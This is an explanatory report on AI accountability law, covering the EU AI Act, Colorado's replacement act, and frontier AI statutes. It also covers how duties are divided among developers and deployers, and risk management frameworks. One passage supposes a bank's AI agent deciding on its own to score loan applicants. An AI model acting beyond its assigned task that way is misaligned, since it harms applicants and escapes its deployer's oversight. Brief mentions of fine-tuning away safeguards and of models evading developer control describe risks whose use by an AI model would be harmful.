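# AI accountability: oversight bodies, supervision and rewards for good-faith risk management

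## What accountability for AI means

AI accountability means making companies that build or use artificial intelligence answer to an outside body for what they do with it. That body is usually a public authority, such as a regulator or a court. Laws written specifically for this purpose are recent. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of them, entered into force in August 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Many of the binding rules there have come from the states.

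In recruitment, for example, one company trains a general-purpose AI model, the EU term for a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A software vendor uses that model to make a tool that ranks job applicants based on their applications. An employer buys the tool and interviews the applicants it ranks highest. The first two companies are developers ("providers" in EU law), and the employer is a deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, all three companies may have contributed, but a woman who never got an interview probably knows only about the employer.

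### Who answers, to whom and for what

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had EU institutions in mind. He points out that modern citizens expect officials to report to them, but in 1085 William I made the landowners of England report their possessions to the crown. Holding AI companies to account is closer to the medieval arrangement, in that private parties report to the state.

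Bovens's definition requires an obligation because a company that publishes safety information voluntarily can stop when publication becomes awkward. Filing reports with an agency that cannot ask follow-up questions does not count either. Consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose them every time, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because forums often approve of what they hear and sometimes reward it. A law that treats careful companies more gently is therefore still a form of accountability, provided somebody checks that the companies are in fact careful.

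In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply this definition to AI and break it into seven questions. Their example is a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. A customer who suspects discriminatory data can demand an explanation of the credit assessment and may get the decision revised. For the hiring tool, the answers depend on the relationship being examined. Here are two such relationships, one of them with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market in an EU country.

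| Question | The vendor before a regulator | The employer before a court |
|---|---|---|
| In what setting? | Product regulation | A discrimination lawsuit |
| Who answers? | The vendor | The employer |
| To whom? | The market surveillance authority | The court |
| About what? | How the vendor designed and tested the tool | Why the employer rejected the applicant |
| By what standard? | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Employment discrimination law |
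| By what process? | Requests for records, inspections | Evidence and testimony |
| What may follow? | An order to correct the tool, a fine | Damages |

Two familiar difficulties follow. One, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands, is that outsiders cannot easily work out who contributed what when a result passes through several people or organizations. For example, the employer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the model. The other, the problem of many eyes, is that one company answers to several forums that want different information and apply different criteria. Novelli and colleagues warn that AI can produce both failures, so that nobody answers for some harms while procedures multiply elsewhere.

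### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People often use words such as "responsibility" and "liability" as synonyms for accountability, but the differences matter when money or penalties are at stake. Responsibility can be entirely private. An engineer at the vendor may feel responsible for the tool, but if nobody outside can question the engineer's work, there is no accountability. As Novelli and colleagues put it, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." Conversely, under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even though nobody there did anything morally wrong.

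Liability means being legally exposed to paying compensation or a penalty. An accountability process can end in liability, but either can occur without the other. A company that settles a lawsuit early may pay a good deal and explain very little, while a regulator can demand the vendor's test records before any applicant has been harmed.

Transparency is the word most often confused with accountability. Bovens insists that it is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige any forum to examine it. This matters for the American state laws on the most capable models, which rely heavily on published documents. Regulators, journalists and rivals can check those documents, but someone still has to do so and have the power to act on what they find. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency that had collected more than 1,400 public comments,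 describes the connection as a chain. Documents and access to systems make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as regulation and liability.

### Why AI companies are hard to hold to account

The largest obstacle to accountability is that the company knows far more about its system than the regulator does. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or security. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

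The gap is widest for AI systems that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how EU and US rules treat these systems, which often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Internal use generates none of the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does. California's law requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper observe that it does not require the underlying evaluation data or provide an independent way to verify the summaries. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

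The hiring tool's vendor and the employer face the same gap. EU law requires the model developer to give the vendor information about the model, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that this information is generic and does not address the risks of a particular use. The employer knows even less than the vendor. The developer's own knowledge is also limited, so even a regulator with access to all the company's files would not learn what the company had failed to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in a medical setting, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

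The second obstacle is that some of the harm falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers. Employers, not job applicants, buy hiring software, and they seldom learn about the good candidates it ranked too low, so the developer may never lose sales over the mistake. Outsiders can also suffer physical harm, as when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Companies still have a private reason to be careful, but it is weaker than it would be if they bore all the harm themselves.

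The capabilities of the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover the most capable models, show how a legal definition can become outdated. They define these models by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers can now also improve results by using more computation while the model is answering, which a training threshold does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out useless or damaging, while waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed to harm.

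### Rules on outcomes, technology and management

A regulator who knows less than the company has to decide what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort the options by the stage of the company's work they apply to. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the method to the company. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or the steps. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the company to identify its own hazards, choose controls and check that they work.

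In their analysis, the type of rule that suits an industry depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about, and on how alike the companies are and how stable their technology is. A performance rule is practical when measurement is cheap. If every plant runs in much the same way for years, the government can work out a good method once and prescribe it. When results are hard to measure and companies differ widely, both of these older approaches become costly, and the case for management-based rules is strongest.

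Food safety is a clear example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to map their production process, find the points where contamination could occur and set their own limit for each point. The plants also had to monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records that the department could inspect. The government could penalize a plant whose plan fell short of the requirements or that shipped contaminated food.

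Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this pattern unusually well, because AI systems are built and used in so many different ways and keep changing after release. Rules that prescribe methods tend to be ineffective. If a rule bans the use of race as a variable, a model can still pick up the same pattern from postal codes, and the ban may even stop a developer from testing for the problem. Performance rules can still work for narrow products, such as an AI braking system that has to pass the same test as any other brake. The hiring tool is an intermediate case, because an employer can count how many men and women reach the interview stage, but nobody can write a comparable test for everything the underlying model might do.

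The EU AI Act accordingly relies heavily on management. Its Article 9, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reproduces in part, requires a risk management system for high-risk AI that runs as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The frontier laws have a similar element, the frontier AI framework, which is a published document stating how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Both approaches also include other kinds of rules. The AI Act, for example, bans some practices outright and sets standards for training data. Colorado has moved away from requiring risk management. Its 2024 act would have required many organizations using high-risk AI to run risk management programs, but the replacement concentrates on notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

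Management-based rules are attractive because they leave the important choices to companies, which have the best information. This is also their weakness, because companies' interests overlap only partly with the public's. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits as merely potential until regulators find a way to make companies take the planning seriously. The duty can be loose; a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to write reduction plans but not to carry them out. Results elsewhere have been better, and Coglianese and Crum cite research linking such rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. Still, an official enforcing a management rule has to judge whether a company's effort was honest and competent, which is much harder than checking a measurement.

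### The laws and their dates

Six laws, or groups of provisions, come up repeatedly.

- **EU AI Act.** In force since 1 August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models applying from August 2025. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq reports. It also set 2 December 2026 as the start date for two new prohibitions, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator.
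- **Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.** Signed in June 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026.
- **California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).** Signed on 29 September 2025. DLA Piper (2026) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date.
- **New York Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
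- **Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.** Signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027. The annual audits begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
- **Colorado SB 26-189.** Signed on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

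### One hiring tool under all of them

Suppose that the vendor sells its tool in both Europe and Colorado in early 2028, when all these laws should apply, and that the underlying model is large enough for the frontier laws to cover its developer.

The law assigns duties to each company. In the EU, the model developer must document the model and pass information to the vendor, the vendor must run the risk management system, and the employer must keep logs and monitor the tool in use. Colorado's act applies because the tool materially influences employment decisions, which *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists among the areas the act covers.

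Release control makes a company meet conditions before it may put a system on the market or into use. A vendor of hiring software must complete an assessment of its tool before selling it in the EU, though it carries out the assessment itself. Illinois sets a lighter condition for frontier models. A provision quoted by DLA Piper bars covered developers from operating one in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid the fee. Bovens would class advance permission as control, which is a broader concept than accountability. It becomes accountability when the company has to justify itself to get the permission.

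Supervision is the continuing work of a public body that collects information, investigates and orders changes. The market surveillance authority supervises the tool, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model. A complaint about biased rankings may therefore start with one body and lead to the other.

In an audit, an independent outsider tests a company's claims about itself. Illinois will require the model developer to have one every year, but the auditor will check compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, so the developer could pass even if the hiring tool still ranks women too low.

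Rewards for good faith reduce or remove the penalty for a company that made an honest and reasonable attempt to comply. They matter most when the company finds the fault itself. Amazon, for example, found that an experimental hiring algorithm trained on records of mostly male applicants favored men, and abandoned it. A vendor that tests its tool for such a fault, fixes it and tells its customers also creates written evidence of its own violation, and lawmakers have to decide how to treat that evidence.

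Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. An applicant rejected through an AI tool might sue the employer, which would prefer a contract that makes the vendor pay. Colorado's act limits such contracts by voiding clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of such tools, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to check their contracts for these clauses immediately. Insurance spreads the remaining cost by moving covered losses to an insurer. Before quoting a price, the insurer has a commercial reason to ask how the vendor tested the tool.

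## How duties are divided among developers, deployers and others

A law on AI has to specify which of the companies behind a product must test it, explain it, monitor it in use and stop it when it goes wrong. The EU and Colorado divide these duties by what each company does with the system. California, New York and Illinois choose which developers to regulate by model size and revenue. Economics offers a rule for assigning such duties that can be used to judge both approaches.

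### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. When several companies could each reduce the expected harm by the same amount, the duty belongs with the one that can do so at the lowest cost.

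Suppose fifty banks use the same model to score loan applicants, and it gives members of an ethnic minority scores that are too low. The fault costs rejected borrowers €5 million a year in total. The vendor could find and correct it for €200,000. If the banks each did so separately for €30,000, they would spend €1.5 million in total. The duty to find and correct the fault should therefore go to the vendor.

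Suppose the vendor trained the model on people with regular salaries, and one bank lends in a farming region where many minority applicants have seasonal incomes. If the fault appears only at that bank, the bank should check for it, because it already holds the records that the vendor would have to obtain. The rule therefore assigns duties for each fault separately, and one credit model can easily have both kinds of fault.

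*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a broader division of duties, based on each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated user (here the bank) would still be accountable first. A company's contribution would count even if someone else could have acted more cheaply.

Companies can also move costs between themselves by contract. The bank can pay the vendor to test, for example, if the vendor can do it for less. If bargaining were free and everyone affected took part, it would hardly matter which company the law first made responsible. But the bank cannot easily tell how well the vendor tested, the stronger company can push the cost onto the weaker one, and rejected borrowers have no part in the negotiation. Lawmakers also seldom know what a precaution costs each company, so they rely on things they can observe, such as a company's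 role, computing power or revenue.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list that includes hiring, education and the credit scoring of individuals. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety law, as some medical devices do.

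| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | The company that supplies the system, or puts it into service, under its own name | Manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and accuracy, complete a conformity assessment |
| Deployer | An organization that uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, check input data, monitor it and keep logs, suspend use if a risk emerges |
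| Importer | An EU company that brings in a system bearing a non-EU company's name | Check that the provider did the assessment and paperwork, hold back a system that seems not to comply |
| Distributor | Any other company that passes the system along the supply chain | Check the markings and instructions, hold back a system that seems not to comply |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that puts the model on the market under its own name | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law; for the most advanced models, assess and reduce systemic risks |

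The definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* includes a company that has someone else develop the system. A bank that commissions a credit model from a contractor and runs it under its own name is therefore the provider.

Deployers have lighter duties, most of which call for reasonable care. A bank, for example, must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The duty to suspend is stricter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that it applies as soon as the deployer has reason to think a risk may exist.

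The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The duties for such models already apply.

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were many national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both providers' and deployers' duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

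A grace period also applies to vendors that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date. They can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. The benefit may not last long for AI products, since a credit model, for example, becomes less accurate as the economy changes if it is never updated.

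### How a company changes role

The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways a deployer, importer or distributor can become the provider of a system it did not build. The company can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify such a system, or change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

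A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. The retailer has probably become a provider and needs a new conformity assessment.

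Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings menu. Any of these could change which groups the tool favors. Because the test compares each change with the original assessment, the vendor can influence how a change is classified by deciding how much that assessment covers. A broader assessment costs the vendor more, but it lets customers make more changes without accidentally becoming providers.

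General-purpose systems have no such assessment to compare with. If a company connects one to a program that filters CVs into a shortlist, it has clearly created a high-risk system and become its provider. If it gives every employee a general assistant and somebody in personnel uses it to compare candidates' degrees, the answer is unclear. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, but the concern is reasonable. An employer in that position could not carry out a provider's duties without a lot of help from the developer.

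The 2026 amendments make that help more specific. When a new provider takes over, the original one must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to remove them. A separate rule, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and access.

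The rules for modifying a general-purpose model differ from those for modifying a system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose, becomes a provider only if this uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Most modifiers will stay well below this threshold, and those that exceed it are responsible only for their modification. *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, adds that the threshold is an "indicative criterion" and applies only to downstream companies, because later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

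### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 act resembled the EU approach. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The act's other requirements included risk management programs, annual impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

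The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it while complaining of its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and soon set up a group to revise it. xAI then sued. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but by late April a federal magistrate judge had postponed enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's planned request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later.

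The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the 2024 act's duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments, along with its defenses for careful companies. It applies to automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. They must also notify deployers of material updates. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

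The deployer must notify people before it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the act, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

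Colorado's new AI act does not require anyone to look for discrimination, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that many companies will do so anyway because of the act's liability provisions. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Neither can pass its share to the other, because the act voids indemnities for a company's own discrimination. The act makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Both can still buy insurance.

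Judged by the economic rule, the limit on contracts prevents some useful bargains, such as a vendor offering to bear the whole risk for a higher price. But it also stops a large vendor from using its standard terms to push the cost of its own faults onto small customers, who can do nothing about those faults. Goodwin's argument is plausible, but it depends on people suing. More people will learn from the notices that software helped to reject them, but they won't learn how it treated everybody else, which they often have to prove in a discrimination claim.

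Enforcement may also start later than the duties do. The court order, which Proskauer quotes, also covers the replacement law. It bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, which xAI has 28 days to file after the state adopts its final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. The statute requires final rules by 1 January 2027, when most of its duties begin.

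### Compute and revenue thresholds

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes a template shared by the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and has annual gross revenue of more than $500 million counts as a large frontier developer. These developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a frontier AI framework. The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define almost identically as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Examples include a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

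The economic rule supports giving these duties to the developer, because only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has it. Compute is a convenient way to decide which developers to cover. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can plan for the duties. Large amounts are also hard to hide because they show up in chip purchases and electricity bills, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. The argument for a revenue threshold is that a safety team or an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the same duty is a far greater burden on a start-up or a university.

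However, some dangerous models may fall below the compute threshold, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations as training methods improve, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. As chips get cheaper, models that are nowhere near the frontier may also end up above the threshold. The AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

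The revenue threshold is harder to defend on grounds of risk. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and still not count as large, even though the damage its model could do does not depend on its sales. Revenue is a weak basis for deciding who has to test for catastrophic risks, though a reasonable one for simplifying paperwork.

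### The bank's credit model under each law

The frontier laws would do little for the bank's rejected borrowers, because a credit model needs far less computing power than the models they cover, and lending discrimination is not a catastrophic risk as they define it. The EU and Colorado laws do cover both companies.

| | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| What could it have known? | The gaps in the training data and how the model scored different groups in tests | Who applied, whom it rejected and who repaid |
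| What could it have done? | Correct the model for every customer | Check results locally, override scores, stop using the model |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Must look for and correct bias before sale | Must oversee and monitor the model, and suspend it if a risk emerges |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Must disclose training data categories and known limitations | Must give notice, explain refusals and offer human review |

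The AI Act follows the economic rule closely when the fault lies in the training data, because it makes the vendor responsible for finding such faults. It follows the rule less closely when the fault appears only among seasonal workers who apply to one bank. To detect that fault, the bank may need to know its applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally prevents it from processing. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For instance, the bank must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not work, and it must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias. But the amendments expressly create no obligation to check for bias. The bank must assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, which might reveal the problem but does not replace testing the results.

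Correcting the fault could also turn the bank into the provider. If the bank retrains the model on its own borrowers' data and the vendor's conformity assessment did not cover this, the retraining may count as a substantial modification. A cautious bank might therefore leave the model alone and complain to the vendor. Vendors could avoid this problem by including local retraining in the original assessment.

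Colorado's 2024 act exempted many banks, but its replacement does not. A bank that sends the refusal notices required by federal credit law can use them for Colorado too, if they contain the necessary information. Under the new act, using such technology is not a defense to discrimination, even if the bank bought the model from someone else. The vendor is liable only for uses it intended or advertised, so if a bank used a model sold for credit cards to decide on mortgages, only the bank would be liable.

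After the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the data protection regulator rejected this defense, reasoning that an organization takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

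### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. They cannot then recall the model or see how people use it. Nearly everything they can do to prevent misuse has to happen before release, and later precautions depend on people they may never hear of.

Under EU law, the original developer of a model keeps its duties as the model's provider. PPC Land reports that this holds even when another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded that market. The vendor of the product is then responsible for the system. Article 25 exempts suppliers of other free and open-source components from signing a written agreement with providers of high-risk systems, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer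 could negotiate an agreement with everyone who downloads its files.

The bigger gap concerns people who modify the model. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the one-third rule will almost never make the modifier a provider. If the modified model then goes into a credit tool, the tool's vendor has the duties of a high-risk provider. If somebody only republishes the modified model, these rules may not require anyone to restore its safeguards. A test based on how a modification changes the model's behavior would fit the economic rule better than one based on compute, but it would be harder to apply because somebody would have to evaluate every modified version.

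### AI agents and connected systems

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal a person has set, and can carry them out using other software, making payments or enlisting other AI systems. Suppose the bank gives its staff a general-purpose agent, and a loan officer tells it to clear a backlog of applications. If the agent decides to sort the applicants by how likely they are to repay, it has in effect become a credit-scoring system, although no one at the bank chose to deploy one.

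The AI Act handles this badly because a change of role depends on somebody changing the system's intended purpose. Schnurr concludes that the provision is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior. Colorado's test depends more on what actually happened. If the ranking affected who got a loan, the bank was probably a deployer and had a duty to notify the applicants beforehand, which it could hardly have done. The agent's developer would probably have no duties, because it never marketed the agent for lending.

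Either company could have prevented this at modest cost. The bank could have denied the agent access to loan files or required approval before it acted on them, and the developer could have built in a check for such uses. But each would have had to foresee the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that regulation normally assumes a company can predict and control the risks of its activities, and that agents weaken both assumptions. EU data protection law takes a simpler approach, making a company that chooses to use an agent responsible for what the agent does with personal data. This gives the bank a reason to restrict the agent's permissions until it knows more, though it may seem harsh if the bank could not have predicted the result.

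Ordinary systems can also affect each other in unforeseen ways. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's model to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second vendor's ward monitor uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the risk model more accurate for elderly patients. The monitor now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may get worse at spotting patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital knows that the two systems are connected, so it is in the best position to retest the monitor after each update, provided the first vendor tells it in advance.

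## How to tell effective risk management from paperwork

The EU AI Act and the state frontier laws require developers to manage risk, but a company can run a risk management program without managing much risk. A careful company and a careless one may produce almost the same documents. To tell them apart, a supervisor has to know what each step of the program should change.

### The steps of a program

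Suppose a developer is preparing to release a more capable model. A complete program has eight steps.

1. Identify the risks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and searches for dangers that nobody has listed before.
2. Estimate them. It works out how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Set limits. It decides how much risk it will accept, and which test results would show that the model exceeds this.
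4. Apply safeguards. It might add a classifier, a second model that screens questions and answers, and tighten security around the model's weights.
5. Test the safeguards. It has people try to get past the classifier, fixes what they find and has them try again.
6. Assign a responsible officer, with the authority to stop a release and the staff to do the job.
7. Monitor the model after release for misuse and for new ways around the safeguards.
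8. Revise the earlier steps in light of what went wrong.

The order matters. A developer that sets its limits after seeing the test results can simply choose limits that the model meets.

For the second step, NIST, the US standards agency, describes a common method of multiplying the impact of a harm by its likelihood. A fault with a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people scores 100, while one with a 90% chance of harming 50 people scores 45, so the first deserves attention sooner. The method works much less well for rare catastrophes. If nobody knows whether the chance of a million deaths is one in a million or one in a thousand, the score could be 1 or 1,000.

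### Four texts on the same steps

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. NIST is now revising it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that such standards govern an organization's processes in general, with risk management as only one component.

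The other two texts apply to the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. State law requires large frontier developers to have a frontier AI framework, and the table uses California's version.

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code chapter | California framework |
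|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Map the system's context and possible impacts | Assess risks and effects on people and society | Cover four named risks and search for others | Describe how the developer identifies catastrophic capabilities |
| Estimate | Measure, for example by impact and likelihood | Assess consequences and likelihood | Test the model, model the risks, estimate severity and probability | Describe the assessment method |
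| Set limits | The organization chooses its tolerance | The organization chooses its criteria | The developer defines measurable risk tiers and justifies them | The developer chooses its thresholds |
| Apply safeguards | Prioritize and treat risks | Select controls and justify omissions | Apply safety and security measures; do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Describe mitigations and security for model weights |
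| Test | Evaluate regularly | Evaluate performance, audit internally | Test safeguards, usually with outside evaluators too | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Assign responsibility | Define roles; executives take responsibility | Top management assigns roles | Assign roles and provide resources | Describe internal governance |
| Monitor | Plan monitoring and incident response | Monitor and measure | Monitor after release, report serious incidents | Describe how the developer handles incidents |
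| Revise | Review periodically | Improve continually | Review the framework at least yearly | Review yearly, publish reasons for material changes |

The Code is the most demanding of the four for a frontier developer, because it specifies some of the risks and requires a decision not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable. California mostly asks developers to describe their own approach and makes them follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since it is hard to violate a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

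Ziosi and colleagues compared five AI developers' risk management frameworks with ISO's general risk standards and its guidance on AI risk. The frameworks were more specific about dangerous capabilities, and some included incident reporting, which the general standards did not address explicitly. But the standards require a company to give risk management enough resources, and most of the frameworks were unclear about this or didn't mention it.

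### How much risk is acceptable?

The main criticism of all four texts is that they prescribe a process without specifying how much risk is acceptable. A developer could complete every step conscientiously and still accept a risk that most of the public would reject. Aviation regulators, by contrast, generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

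Some developers have put numbers on the severity of harm. xAI's framework sets a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied combined severity with probability. A company that promises to prevent severe harm without stating what probability of it is acceptable has not set a limit that anyone can check.

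The usual reply is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to enforce a numerical limit. Aircraft makers have data from many millions of flights and failure rates for individual parts, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even testing for a dangerous ability is difficult. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

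This reply is a convincing reason not to set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it does not excuse the lack of other limits. A developer can measure how often expert attackers get past its classifier, and could promise not to release a model if the attackers succeed in more than 1% of attempts. None of the twelve companies came close to setting such a limit. It would at least give a supervisor something to check, although the attackers' success rate is not the same as the risk to the public.

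### How developers' frameworks score

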